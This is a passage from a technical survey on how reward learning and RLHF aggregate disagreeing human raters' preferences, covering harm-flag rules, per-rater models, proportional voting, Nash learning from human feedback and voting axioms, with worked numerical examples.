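| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and stress that keeping every rating did 53% better than using the majority vote. But keeping every rating also gave about three times as many labels. The average and the majority vote each give one label per response, so comparing those two gives better evidence of whether disagreement is useful.

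Choosing a single rating at random represents minority views in proportion to their numbers, yet it did slightly worse than taking the majority, which complicates the explanation. The average may have done well because it reduces noise and records how strongly people felt. Requiring full agreement left very little training data, because raters differed on 85% of the responses. Lowering toxicity is also a different goal from representing the raters' views faithfully.

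If the loss is linear, a developer with a fixed budget may do better to collect one vote on each of many pairs than several votes on each of fewer pairs. *Judging with Confidence* compared two language models trained to judge responses, one on 50,000 pairs with one vote each and the other on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The first agreed with the majority on 87% of test pairs and the second on 83%. However, the votes came from a language model playing different personas. The two judges also learned by different algorithms, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

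### Rules for harm flags

Safety datasets often record whether each rater finds a response harmful. A majority rule is risky because a harm may be visible only to the people it affects. Suppose one person in five finds an item harmful, and raters mistakenly flag a harmless item 5% of the time. Five randomly drawn raters judge each item. A flag scores 8 out of 10 for severity, and no flag scores 0. The third rule below flags an item if its mean severity is at least 3, which takes two flags.

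| Rule | Chance of flagging the contested item | False alarms per 1,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 67% | 226 |
| Most raters flag it | 6% | 1 |
| Mean severity is at least 3 | 26% | 23 |

The "any rater" rule takes the maximum of the votes, so extra raters can only add flags. With 20 raters, it catches the contested item 99% of the time but also flags 64% of harmless items. The majority rule catches the contested item less often as the panel grows.

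The mean severity rule averages the ratings before applying a threshold, so a larger panel helps if the threshold is well placed. The contested item has an expected severity of 1.6 and the harmless item 0.4. With 50 raters and a threshold of 1, the rule flags 90% of contested items and about 1% of harmless ones. With five raters, the same threshold would be equivalent to the "any rater" rule. Mean severity also depends on how people use the scale. If the concerned raters gave a 4 instead of an 8, five raters and a threshold of 3 would flag the contested item less than 1% of the time.

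Evidence from real raters suggests that majority flags miss concerns that particular groups share. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted readable rules to raters' safety judgments. For most demographic groups, it found rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The paper proposes adding those rules to the model of the majority. Since a rule can only make an item look more unsafe, this works like an "any group" rule and can add false alarms but not remove them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recounts a related argument that if an offensive statement targets a group that is a minority of the raters, the majority may be systematically wrong, and more raters from the same pool won't help.

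### What disagreement contains

Some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Some labels are simply wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which recorded preferences to reverse, and human checkers agreed with 92% of a sample of the reversals.

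Zhang and colleagues found that errors explain only a small part of the disagreement in their datasets. They hand-classified samples of the pairs with clear disagreement (39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2), often assigning several causes to a pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. But they inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, so some of the differences they noted may not have mattered to any rater.

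As the opening section showed, noisy raters with the same values can produce the same votes as fixed camps with opposite values. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third source of such votes, people who have no preference but must pick something, and prove that anonymous votes are not enough to distinguish the three.

Two changes to data collection separate these cases. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement persists. If raters' repeated answers are independent given their stable views, then

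persistent disagreement = 2 · (chance that two raters differ − chance that one rater differs from their own earlier answer)

where persistent disagreement is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average vote, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. In the running example, two random raters differ 48.5% of the time, but a rater contradicts their own earlier vote only 31.6% of the time, which gives a persistent disagreement of 0.34. In the opening section's other population, where everyone has a gap of −0.345, both rates are 48.5% and the result is zero. Repeated votes therefore detect the minority, but like single votes they barely register how strongly it feels. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data. In practice, raters who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

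A forced choice can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 prompts about local issues, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so a method that keeps one winner would discard a response that most raters found acceptable. For example, an answer about independence might give 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

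The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared interpretations than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If every rating were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The result does show that raters often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

Disagreement can also contain information about people who did not vote. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, answered on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution, while the other trained a neural network on past questions.

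The network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 when answers were reduced to two options, but only ten on a five-point scale. It can learn, for example, that a mildly negative answer from a usually harsh rater predicts positive answers from others, whereas the average treats all raters alike. So the vote share, though unbiased, isn't always the most accurate estimate of a population's preference. Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model on the improved estimates, and their method requires knowing which rater gave which answer.

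### Instruments, witnesses and representatives

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that methods that treat disagreement as noise assume each item has one true label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a middle position, removing records that contradict themselves but modeling differences in how good or bad raters consider a response. Whether one true label exists depends partly on what the developer wants from the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority.

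In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so a label that departs from the designers' view is an error. Majority labels are usually adequate for this. Coyne places Ouyang and colleagues in this role because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose raters partly because the raters agreed with them.

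In the evidence role, raters act as witnesses. If they are reporting on a fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports using the majority vote. When raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes and 92% with eleven. The same formula shrinks A's share in the running example. But if raters are reporting what their community prefers, the split in their votes is itself the fact to be recorded, so Coyne recommends using the vote share.

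In the authority role, raters are representatives whose decisions bind the developer even when it disagrees. This requires a random or representative panel. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, because people outvoted on one issue may win on others, but leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument.

Majority labels can fail even when raters serve in a role that normally justifies majority voting. Most raters in the running example have never used a screen reader. As witnesses to whether a table is usable, they would miss the same problems, so their errors aren't independent and the jury theorem doesn't apply. As representatives, they would outvote the screen-reader users on every question about tables, so the minority would never win on the issue that affects it most.

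Coyne also warns against mixing incompatible roles. For example, a project that wants to learn community standards defeats its purpose if it removes raters for disagreeing with the designers rather than for answering carelessly. He recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer could then use majority labels for factual accuracy and vote shares for tone, but only if raters judge the two separately.

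## Modelling each rater first and averaging afterwards

Vote shares and majority labels both combine raters' preferences after the logistic curve has flattened them. A developer who knows which votes came from whom can reverse the order by fitting a separate model to each rater or rater type and averaging afterwards. The developer can average the rewards, the policies trained on them, or the models' parameters, and the results can differ even if every individual model is perfect.

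### Averaging rewards and averaging policies

In the running example, a reward model fitted only to the majority's votes learns a gap of −1, and one fitted only to the minority's votes learns a gap of +6. The mean gap is +0.4, and a policy trained on it writes A 59.9% of the time.

The developer could instead train a policy for each type. The majority's policy writes A 26.9% of the time and the minority's 99.8%. Their arithmetic mean, weighted by the size of each type, is 41.5%. A system would write A at this rate if it picked a rater type at random for each prompt, with probability proportional to the type's size, and answered using that type's policy.

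Averaging the rewards also amounts to averaging these two policies, but with a geometric mean. Each policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so adding rewards in the exponent multiplies the policies:

π(y) is proportional to π_majority(y)^0.8 · π_minority(y)^0.2

The product is 0.350 for A and 0.234 for B. Dividing by their sum gives 0.599 for A, as before.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) derives both means, which statisticians call linear and logarithmic pooling, from a single objective. It shows that the geometric mean is the policy π with the smallest average KL(π ‖ π_k) over the individual policies π_k. This divergence is large when π often writes something that π_k almost never writes, so one type can nearly veto a response. B's probability falls from 0.585 under the arithmetic mean to 0.401 under the geometric mean because the minority's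 policy gives B a probability of only 0.0025.

The arithmetic mean of 0.415 equals the result of training on pooled votes only because the example has two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. With these settings, each type's policy writes A exactly as often as its raters choose A, so averaging the policies is the same as averaging the votes. At β = 0.1, each type's policy almost always writes the response its raters prefer. The arithmetic mean policy writes A 20% of the time, compared with 3% for pooled votes and 98% for average reward.

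With three responses the match fails even at β = 1. In the earlier example with responses F, G and H, one type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the three methods give these policies:

| Method | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the rewards | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% |
| Average the policies | 43.9% | 49.8% | 6.3% |
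| Pool the votes | 36.6% | 34.2% | 29.2% |

Both types rank H second, and pooling the votes gives H almost five times as much probability as averaging the policies does. The type that loves G would write F or H less than 1% of the time, so its preference between those two hardly affects the average policy. But when raters compare F with H, that type casts half of the votes, and it prefers H.

Averaging rewards has a practical weakness, because it depends on the exact size of the strongest preferences, which votes measure worst. In the running example, A wins only if the minority's gap is above 4, which means the minority chooses A more than 98.2% of the time. Suppose the developer has 100 minority votes on this pair. If one vote goes to B, the fitted gap is 4.6 and A wins, but if two do, the gap is 3.9 and B wins. That second vote would change the average policy by only 0.002.

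### Averaging parameters

Running one reward model per type takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to average the models' parameters into a single model. If each reward model is linear (it multiplies features of a response by weights and adds up the results), averaging the weights gives exactly the average reward.

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so this guarantee does not apply to them. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another outputs 2x with weights 2 and 1, and also with weights −2 and −1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs 0. Averaging is safer for networks that start from the same model and change only slightly, because their outputs are almost linear in the weights over a small enough range. In that case, averaging the weights of reward models approximates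 averaging their rewards, and averaging the weights of policies approximates taking the policies' geometric mean.

### Correcting votes for disagreement

Fitting a model to each type requires knowing which votes belong together. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous votes are not enough to determine the ranking by average reward, but they also showed that a little information about raters can help. Their method needs only pairs of votes from the same person.

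DPO treats the vote share as σ(m), where m is the mean gap. The method adds the correction for disagreement from the opening section, ½ · σ″(m) · variance of the gaps. In the running example, the corrected estimate almost exactly matches the true vote share, but only by luck. The next term of the same series is −0.58, and adding it would give −0.17, which is not a valid probability.

The method also needs an estimate of the variance. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator (a method that minimises an average loss over data points) can learn it from anonymous votes. With paired votes, they train a model to predict how often one rater would choose the first response in both of two comparisons. Giving this model the same comparison twice yields the mean of the raters' squared choice probabilities. Subtracting the square of the vote share leaves the variance of the choice probabilities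 across raters. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve at m converts it into a variance of gaps.

That conversion assumes the curve is nearly straight over the range of the gaps, which fails for a gap of 6. In the running example, the choice probabilities have a variance of 0.085 and the slope at 0.4 is 0.24, so the estimated variance of the gaps is about 1.5, but the true variance is 7.84. Training that starts from the reference policy would recover a gap of 0.39 with the true variance, but would settle at −0.55 with the estimate from paired votes, further from the true mean than the −0.345 that ordinary DPO learns.

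The correction did better in a simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common rater types preferred responses −10, 0 and 10 steps from the prompt, respectively. Average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but DPO favoured 0. The correction moved the policy towards −10 and 10, and multiplying the correction by more than the theory recommends moved the policy even closer to the best policy. This would make sense if the variance was underestimated here too.

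### Learning only from unanimous panels

A developer who can get a vote from every rater type on every pair can recover the average reward exactly, at least in theory. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For one rater, the odds of choosing A are e^Δ. If raters vote independently, the odds multiply:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the gaps)

The raters' gaps are now added before the sigmoid is applied. Suppose each panel in the running example has four majority raters and one minority rater. Their gaps add up to −4 + 6 = 2, so 88% of the unanimous panels favour A. Shirali and colleagues train on the unanimous pairs with a version of the DPO loss that multiplies the policy's gap by the number of raters on the panel. The learned gap is then 2/5 = 0.4, the true mean.

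The fixed mix of types is essential. If developers drew five raters at random for each pair, only 15% of the unanimous panels would favour A, because many of those panels would contain no minority rater.

This loss wastes almost all of the data. In the example, only 0.6% of panels are unanimous, so 100 usable labels would take about 84,000 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on the votes and converges to the right answer must ignore every panel that is not unanimous.

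An example shows why split votes cause trouble. In the most natural split, the four majority raters choose B and the minority rater chooses A. This happens in 28% of panels, but it would happen in only 1.6% if all five raters had a gap of 0.4. Both populations have the same average reward and should produce the same policy, but a loss that used this split would generally treat them differently. Unanimous votes for A are e² times as common as unanimous votes for B in both populations.

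To test the loss on a language model, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of chatbot responses, with votes from three simulated rater types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. They measured how often each trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training votes | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
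| Unanimous votes from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The improvement of 4.3 points amounts to 368 more test pairs. However, the experiment avoided the method's main drawback, the loss of pairs on which raters disagree, because the researchers redrew the three votes for each pair until they agreed. Real raters would have to answer the same question repeatedly until they happened to agree, and fixed opposing camps that choose without noise would never agree.

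Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest a less direct but practical method. A developer trains a reward model for each type of rater, averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons using the average, and runs DPO on the new labels. This uses all the votes, but it requires knowing each rater's type and training several models.

If nobody has recorded the raters' types, an algorithm can try to infer them. An and Du describe methods that alternate between guessing which type of rater cast each vote and updating a policy for each type. A separate rule then picks which policy answers. Single comparisons may not contain enough information to infer the types, so some researchers propose asking raters to rank three responses at a time, which reveals several preferences of one person, much as paired votes do.

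### Averaging preference vectors

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each model has 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the weights form the visitor's preference vector. The researchers then averaged all the vectors into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

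Since the models are linear, this is the same as averaging rewards. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once a single average model represents everyone, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The choice of voting rule therefore hardly matters, and the averaging step has already determined how much each group counts.

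They compared the average model with a Borda vote among rankings sampled from the individual models. Over 3,000 test cases, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. The average is therefore a good shortcut for Borda, but this comparison doesn't measure whether either method is fair to minorities. The agreement may also reflect how similar people's answers are on randomly generated dilemmas. Each visitor made only about 14 comparisons, and even with 30 per voter in a simulation, the fitted models chose the same winner as the true ones only 84% of the time.

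Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority gets its way under this system. They consider two groups. In each group, all members share one vector, and the two groups' vectors are equally long. The angle θ between the vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If cases point in random directions, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of them, which is half at 90° and five-sixths at 150°.

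The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle φ between the majority's vector and the average is given by

tan φ = α · sin θ / (1 − α + α · cos θ)

The minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases, and this fraction falls further below its share of the population as the groups disagree more. For a minority of 25%, φ is 18.4° when θ is 90°, so the minority wins 20% of disputes. When θ is 150°, φ is 13.2° and the minority wins 9%.

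This pattern arises because, when scores are averaged, a 25% minority wins a case only if it cares more than three times as much as the majority. At 90°, the minority often cares about cases where the majority is nearly indifferent. At 150°, the groups mostly care about the same cases and want opposite things, so the minority rarely cares that much more. Someone who wants to maximise average reward would accept the 9%, but someone who thinks each group deserves a share of the decisions would not.

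Other rules treat the minority quite differently:

| Rule | Disputes the 25% minority wins at 90° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | 0% |
| Average of preference vectors | 20% | 9% |
| A randomly drawn rater decides each case | 25% | 25% |
| Proportional rule over many cases | about 25% | about 25% |

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean also gives the minority nothing in this setting, as Feffer and colleagues note. Drawing a rater at random gives each group exactly its share, and an arithmetic mean of policies does nearly the same when the KL penalty is weak. Feffer and colleagues report the long-standing objections that a random draw leaves too much to chance and disregards everyone except the person drawn. A random draw also takes no account of how strongly raters feel, so the minority may lose the cases that matter most to it while winning others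 it hardly cares about.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires the policy to be proportional. Each group's favourite response must have a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the group's share of the population. By this standard, the majority fares worse than the minority under average reward in the running example. The average-reward policy gives B, the favourite of 80% of raters, a probability of 40%, half the majority's share. The minority's favourite gets about three times the minority's share.

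### Proportional wins over many decisions

A system that makes many decisions can divide them among groups without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voting rules that make a group more likely to win after it has often lost. In each round, every voter approves one or more of the available options.

Their simplest rule, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of 1, which the winning option's supporters share. It picks the option that keeps the highest total load among its supporters as low as possible. Suppose three voters always agree with each other and disagree with a fourth. A first win would give each majority voter a load of 1/3 but would give the fourth voter a load of 1, so the majority wins. Each majority voter's total would reach 2/3 after a second win, so the majority wins again,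 and 1 after a third, which ties with the fourth voter. If the majority wins the tie, another win would raise each member's total to 4/3, so the fourth voter wins the fourth round. Over four rounds, the fourth voter gets one decision.

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) reaches the same split by changing the order of the sums. An ordinary vote adds up support across voters in each round and then picks a winner. PAV first counts how many decisions each voter approves over all rounds, converts that count k into a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and then adds up the scores across voters. Each further win adds less to a voter's score, so a group that has won nothing has a strong claim to the next decision. In the four-voter example, giving the minority no wins, one win or two wins produces total scores of 6.25, 6.5 and 6, so PAV gives it one.

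PAV requires all the votes in advance, whereas Sequential Phragmén can be run round by round without later votes but offers a weaker guarantee. If a quarter of the voters agree in every round, Sequential Phragmén ensures that at least one of them approves the outcome in a quarter of the rounds (rounded down), though it need not be the same person each time. PAV ensures that the same member of the group approves that many outcomes.

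Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each of 197 countries and let the models vote on 100 decisions chosen to provoke disagreement. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of responses from every country. The combined model chose the same option as a simple vote count in 84% of the rounds, so equal samples did not make it blend the countries' views in proportion. The proportional rules distributed wins more equally and left the countries in the bottom quarter better off. Because the test used cases with high disagreement and counted every country equally, it does not show how often people would notice the difference.

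Proportionality may do little harm to the average voter. On ballots from elections in California and Colorado, PAV made outcomes more equal than ordinary vote counting did, and the average number of outcomes a voter approved barely fell.

These rules seem harder to apply to a chatbot. They need a stable set of voters and a running record of who has won, while a language model usually answers each prompt separately. Chandak and colleagues suggest treating each token as a decision and several language models as the voters. But consecutive tokens depend on one another, and a response that switches styles halfway through a sentence might please nobody. The rules also count approvals without considering how much each one matters to the voter. The screen-reader users in the running example would probably rather win every decision about tables than a fifth of all decisions.

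### Personal models instead of an average

A developer who already has a model for each rater type may not need to average them. In the running example, the best single response has an average reward of 2.8. If each type instead receives its favourite, B for the majority and A for the minority, the average rises to 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 6 = 3.6.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared separate reward models with a pooled one. The study simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons of responses to 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. An algorithm sorted the raters into three clusters by the responses they had chosen, and each cluster got its own reward model. Accuracy on new raters rose from 46.9% with the pooled model to 67.9% with the separate ones, and the difference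 between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about majorities and minorities than Gopinadh and colleagues suggest. They call one group the majority, but all three were the same size, so the pooled model's errors cannot come from one group outnumbering another. The pooled model also did worse than a coin toss, which makes it a weak baseline. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, and the supposed majority went from the highest accuracy to the lowest. The study did not train a policy, so the method's effect on responses is unknown.

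*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues more broadly for personal models. An average can describe a user who does not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a single model will suit one group badly, and it will suit someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style badly in all three. Gârbacea also cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than others. Personal models may be practical, because developers can store a small set of extra parameters for each user instead of a whole model.

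There are serious objections to personalized models. A model that knows what persuades a particular person could manipulate them or keep confirming what they already believe. Regulators will also find it harder to check how models behave if everyone uses a different one. Gârbacea replies that a single model imposes the majority's norms on everyone, and proposes "bounded personalization" as a compromise, in which tone, length and format could vary freely. Sensitive topics would need safeguards such as user control. Factual accuracy and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone.

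A personal model must also learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that reads a person's past choices and predicts the next one without retraining. The paper proves that the transformer's predictions can stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

The cause is again that the averaging happens after the logistic curve. The transformer averages a person's choices and then applies a fixed linear formula to recover the person's values, but the curve has already compressed large differences in value. Suppose choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1. Someone whose values for A and B differ by 1 in A's favor has an average choice of 0.46, and someone whose values differ by 6 has an average of 0.995. A linear formula that is right for the first person would estimate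 the second person's difference at only 2.15.

Sun and colleagues solve this by also recording how long each choice took, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Their proof concerns one simple architecture, though they present the failure as a limit of binary choices. In the same setting, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to one person's choices would recover the values, given enough varied comparisons.

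Personal models remove the need for an average only where a response affects nobody but the user. The screen-reader users can have their format without affecting the majority, but two people who disagree about whether a model should help with a dangerous request cannot both get what they want. Someone also has to decide where the bounds of bounded personalization lie. Gârbacea would leave this to transparent public deliberation, which again has to combine the views of people who disagree.

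## Choosing by head-to-head majorities instead of an average score

When people have to share one response, a developer can set average scores aside and ask which response would win a majority vote against each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If raters always choose the response they rank higher, the win rates are:

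| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

X beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Y has the highest Borda score, so a reward model fitted to the pooled votes ranks Y first.

### The case for each winner

The simplest argument for X is that most raters like it best, so no other response would beat it in a majority vote. Y's lead also depends on Z, a response that everyone ranks below Y. Without Z, X wins by 60% to 40%. If X and Y are equally common among the sampled responses, Y leads only when Z makes up more than a fifth of them.

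That share may have little to do with anyone's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model tends to write many variants of the same answer, and each variant counts as another opponent. The paper describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This keeps each variant from counting as a full opponent, but someone still has to define when two responses are close.

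The argument for Y is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank X last. Broad acceptability raises a response's Borda score, although Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the score favours bland responses over distinctive ones. Z's position may also indicate how strongly people feel. The minority places Z between Y and X, while the majority places nothing between X and Y, which suggests that the minority has the larger reward gap.

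X has the higher average reward only if the minority's reward gap in favor of Y is less than 1.5 times the majority's reward gap in favor of X. The rankings don't record the size of either gap.

No rule avoids this kind of trade-off. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recalls the theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow required a method to turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and ignore Z when ranking X against Y. With three or more options, only copying one person's ranking meets all three requirements. Borda fails the last one. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

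### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a training method based on head-to-head comparisons. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the first response's win rate against the second. Because the preference model doesn't have to give each response a single score, it can represent all the win rates in the table above, and even a cycle. With unlimited data, its estimates don't depend on how often each response appeared in the comparisons.

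The win rates then define a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, each policy writes a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers the first response. The method looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise, over π: minimum over π′ of [ mean over y from π and y′ from π′ of p(y, y′) ]

Here p(y, y′) is the win rate of y over y′. Both this objective and the Borda score first average votes over raters. Borda then averages over a fixed set of opponents, whereas Nash learning takes the minimum over every policy an opponent could choose.

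The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching. Since the players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, the equilibrium is to write X every time, because that policy never does worse than 50%, while always writing Y wins only 40% of the time against X.

Voting theorists had studied the same rule for decades under the name maximal lotteries. The rule calculates the margin of each head-to-head vote by subtracting the loser's share from the winner's. It then uses these margins to choose a lottery over the options, such that no other lottery beats it on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning gives the same result if indifferent raters choose at random.

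If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. It mixes responses when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z, 35% rank them Y, Z, X and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by a margin of 0.30, Y beats Z by 0.50, and Z beats X by 0.20. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Response | Share of raters who rank it first | Borda score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
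|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.525 | 50% |
| Y | 35% | 0.550 | 20% |
| Z | 25% | 0.425 | 30% |

The response with the highest Borda score gets the lowest probability. X is safer to choose because Z, the only response that beats it, loses to Y by a large margin. The lottery therefore doesn't give each group a share proportional to its size.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a divided population better than a single winner. In their example, three types of rater in nearly equal numbers produce a cycle of majority preferences, and the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the probability. A small change in the types' shares changes the equilibrium only slightly, but it can switch the reward model's top choice from one response to another. Nash learning also switches abruptly when a response's share of the vote against another passes 50%.

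### Training towards the equilibrium

In practice, each player's objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. A strong penalty brings the result closer to the Borda ranking, because both players stay near the reference policy and each response is compared with roughly the same mix of responses as under that policy. In the first example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the equilibrium policy writes Y 37% of the time and X 36%. X becomes more likely than Y only when β falls below 0.43, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes X 64% of the time and Y 31%. A developer who wants the Condorcet winner therefore needs a fairly weak penalty.

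The algorithm finds the equilibrium by training the model against an opponent that changes along with it. The model and the opponent each write a response, the preference model estimates which one raters would prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the model to win more often. Munos and colleagues use an opponent whose policy is a geometric mean of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the trained policy itself converges to the equilibrium, so the algorithm doesn't have to store and average many earlier versions. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends training against the current policy to image generators. It also penalises large changes between steps, since moving straight to the best reply can make training unstable.

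Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Google's Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours. With the same 60–40 rankings as in the first example, the model trained with RLHF almost always gave the Borda winner, and the model trained with the lottery method almost always gave the Condorcet winner. Removing the third colour reversed the RLHF model's choice but not the lottery model's. With an evenly balanced cycle, the lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one colour. The experiment confirms that both algorithms can reach their theoretical targets when only three answers are possible.

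Results on real text are less clear. Munos and colleagues trained models to write summaries and used a larger language model as the judge. Their best Nash version beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, a version trained against its own current policy won 48.9%, and one trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. They warn that they can't tell from these figures which approach is better, because they did not tune each method's settings and the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

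### Voting axioms that reward learning fails

An axiom, in voting theory, is a property that a good rule should always have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, focus on two:

- **Pareto optimality**: if every rater prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if the head-to-head majorities form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

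A reward model that can assign any score to each response satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the first example, the majorities rank the responses X, Y, Z and the reward model ranks them Y, X, Z.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model with fixed features can fail both axioms under the log loss and other common convex losses. A version of their construction shows how a unanimous preference can lose. Suppose responses have two features, length and warmth, and that 60% of raters value a response at its length plus its warmth, while the other 40% only want it to be short.

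| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If raters always choose the response they value more, every pair splits 60–40, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Length is already evenly spaced, so the model gives length a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero. Suppose there is a fourth response, M′, that is 0.01 shorter and 0.02 warmer than M. All raters slightly prefer M′ to M, but the model scores it lower because it is shorter. Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three responses to keep the comparisons balanced. The unanimous vote for M′ over M then has little influence on the weights, because the two responses are so similar.

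A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that polynomial reward models of any fixed degree can still violate unanimous preferences, as can small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. These worst-case results do not show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that linear models satisfy Pareto optimality when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are equally far apart, but pairwise majority consistency can fail even then.

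Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the axiom also applies when the "voters" are a few written principles. A developer would not want a response to receive a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

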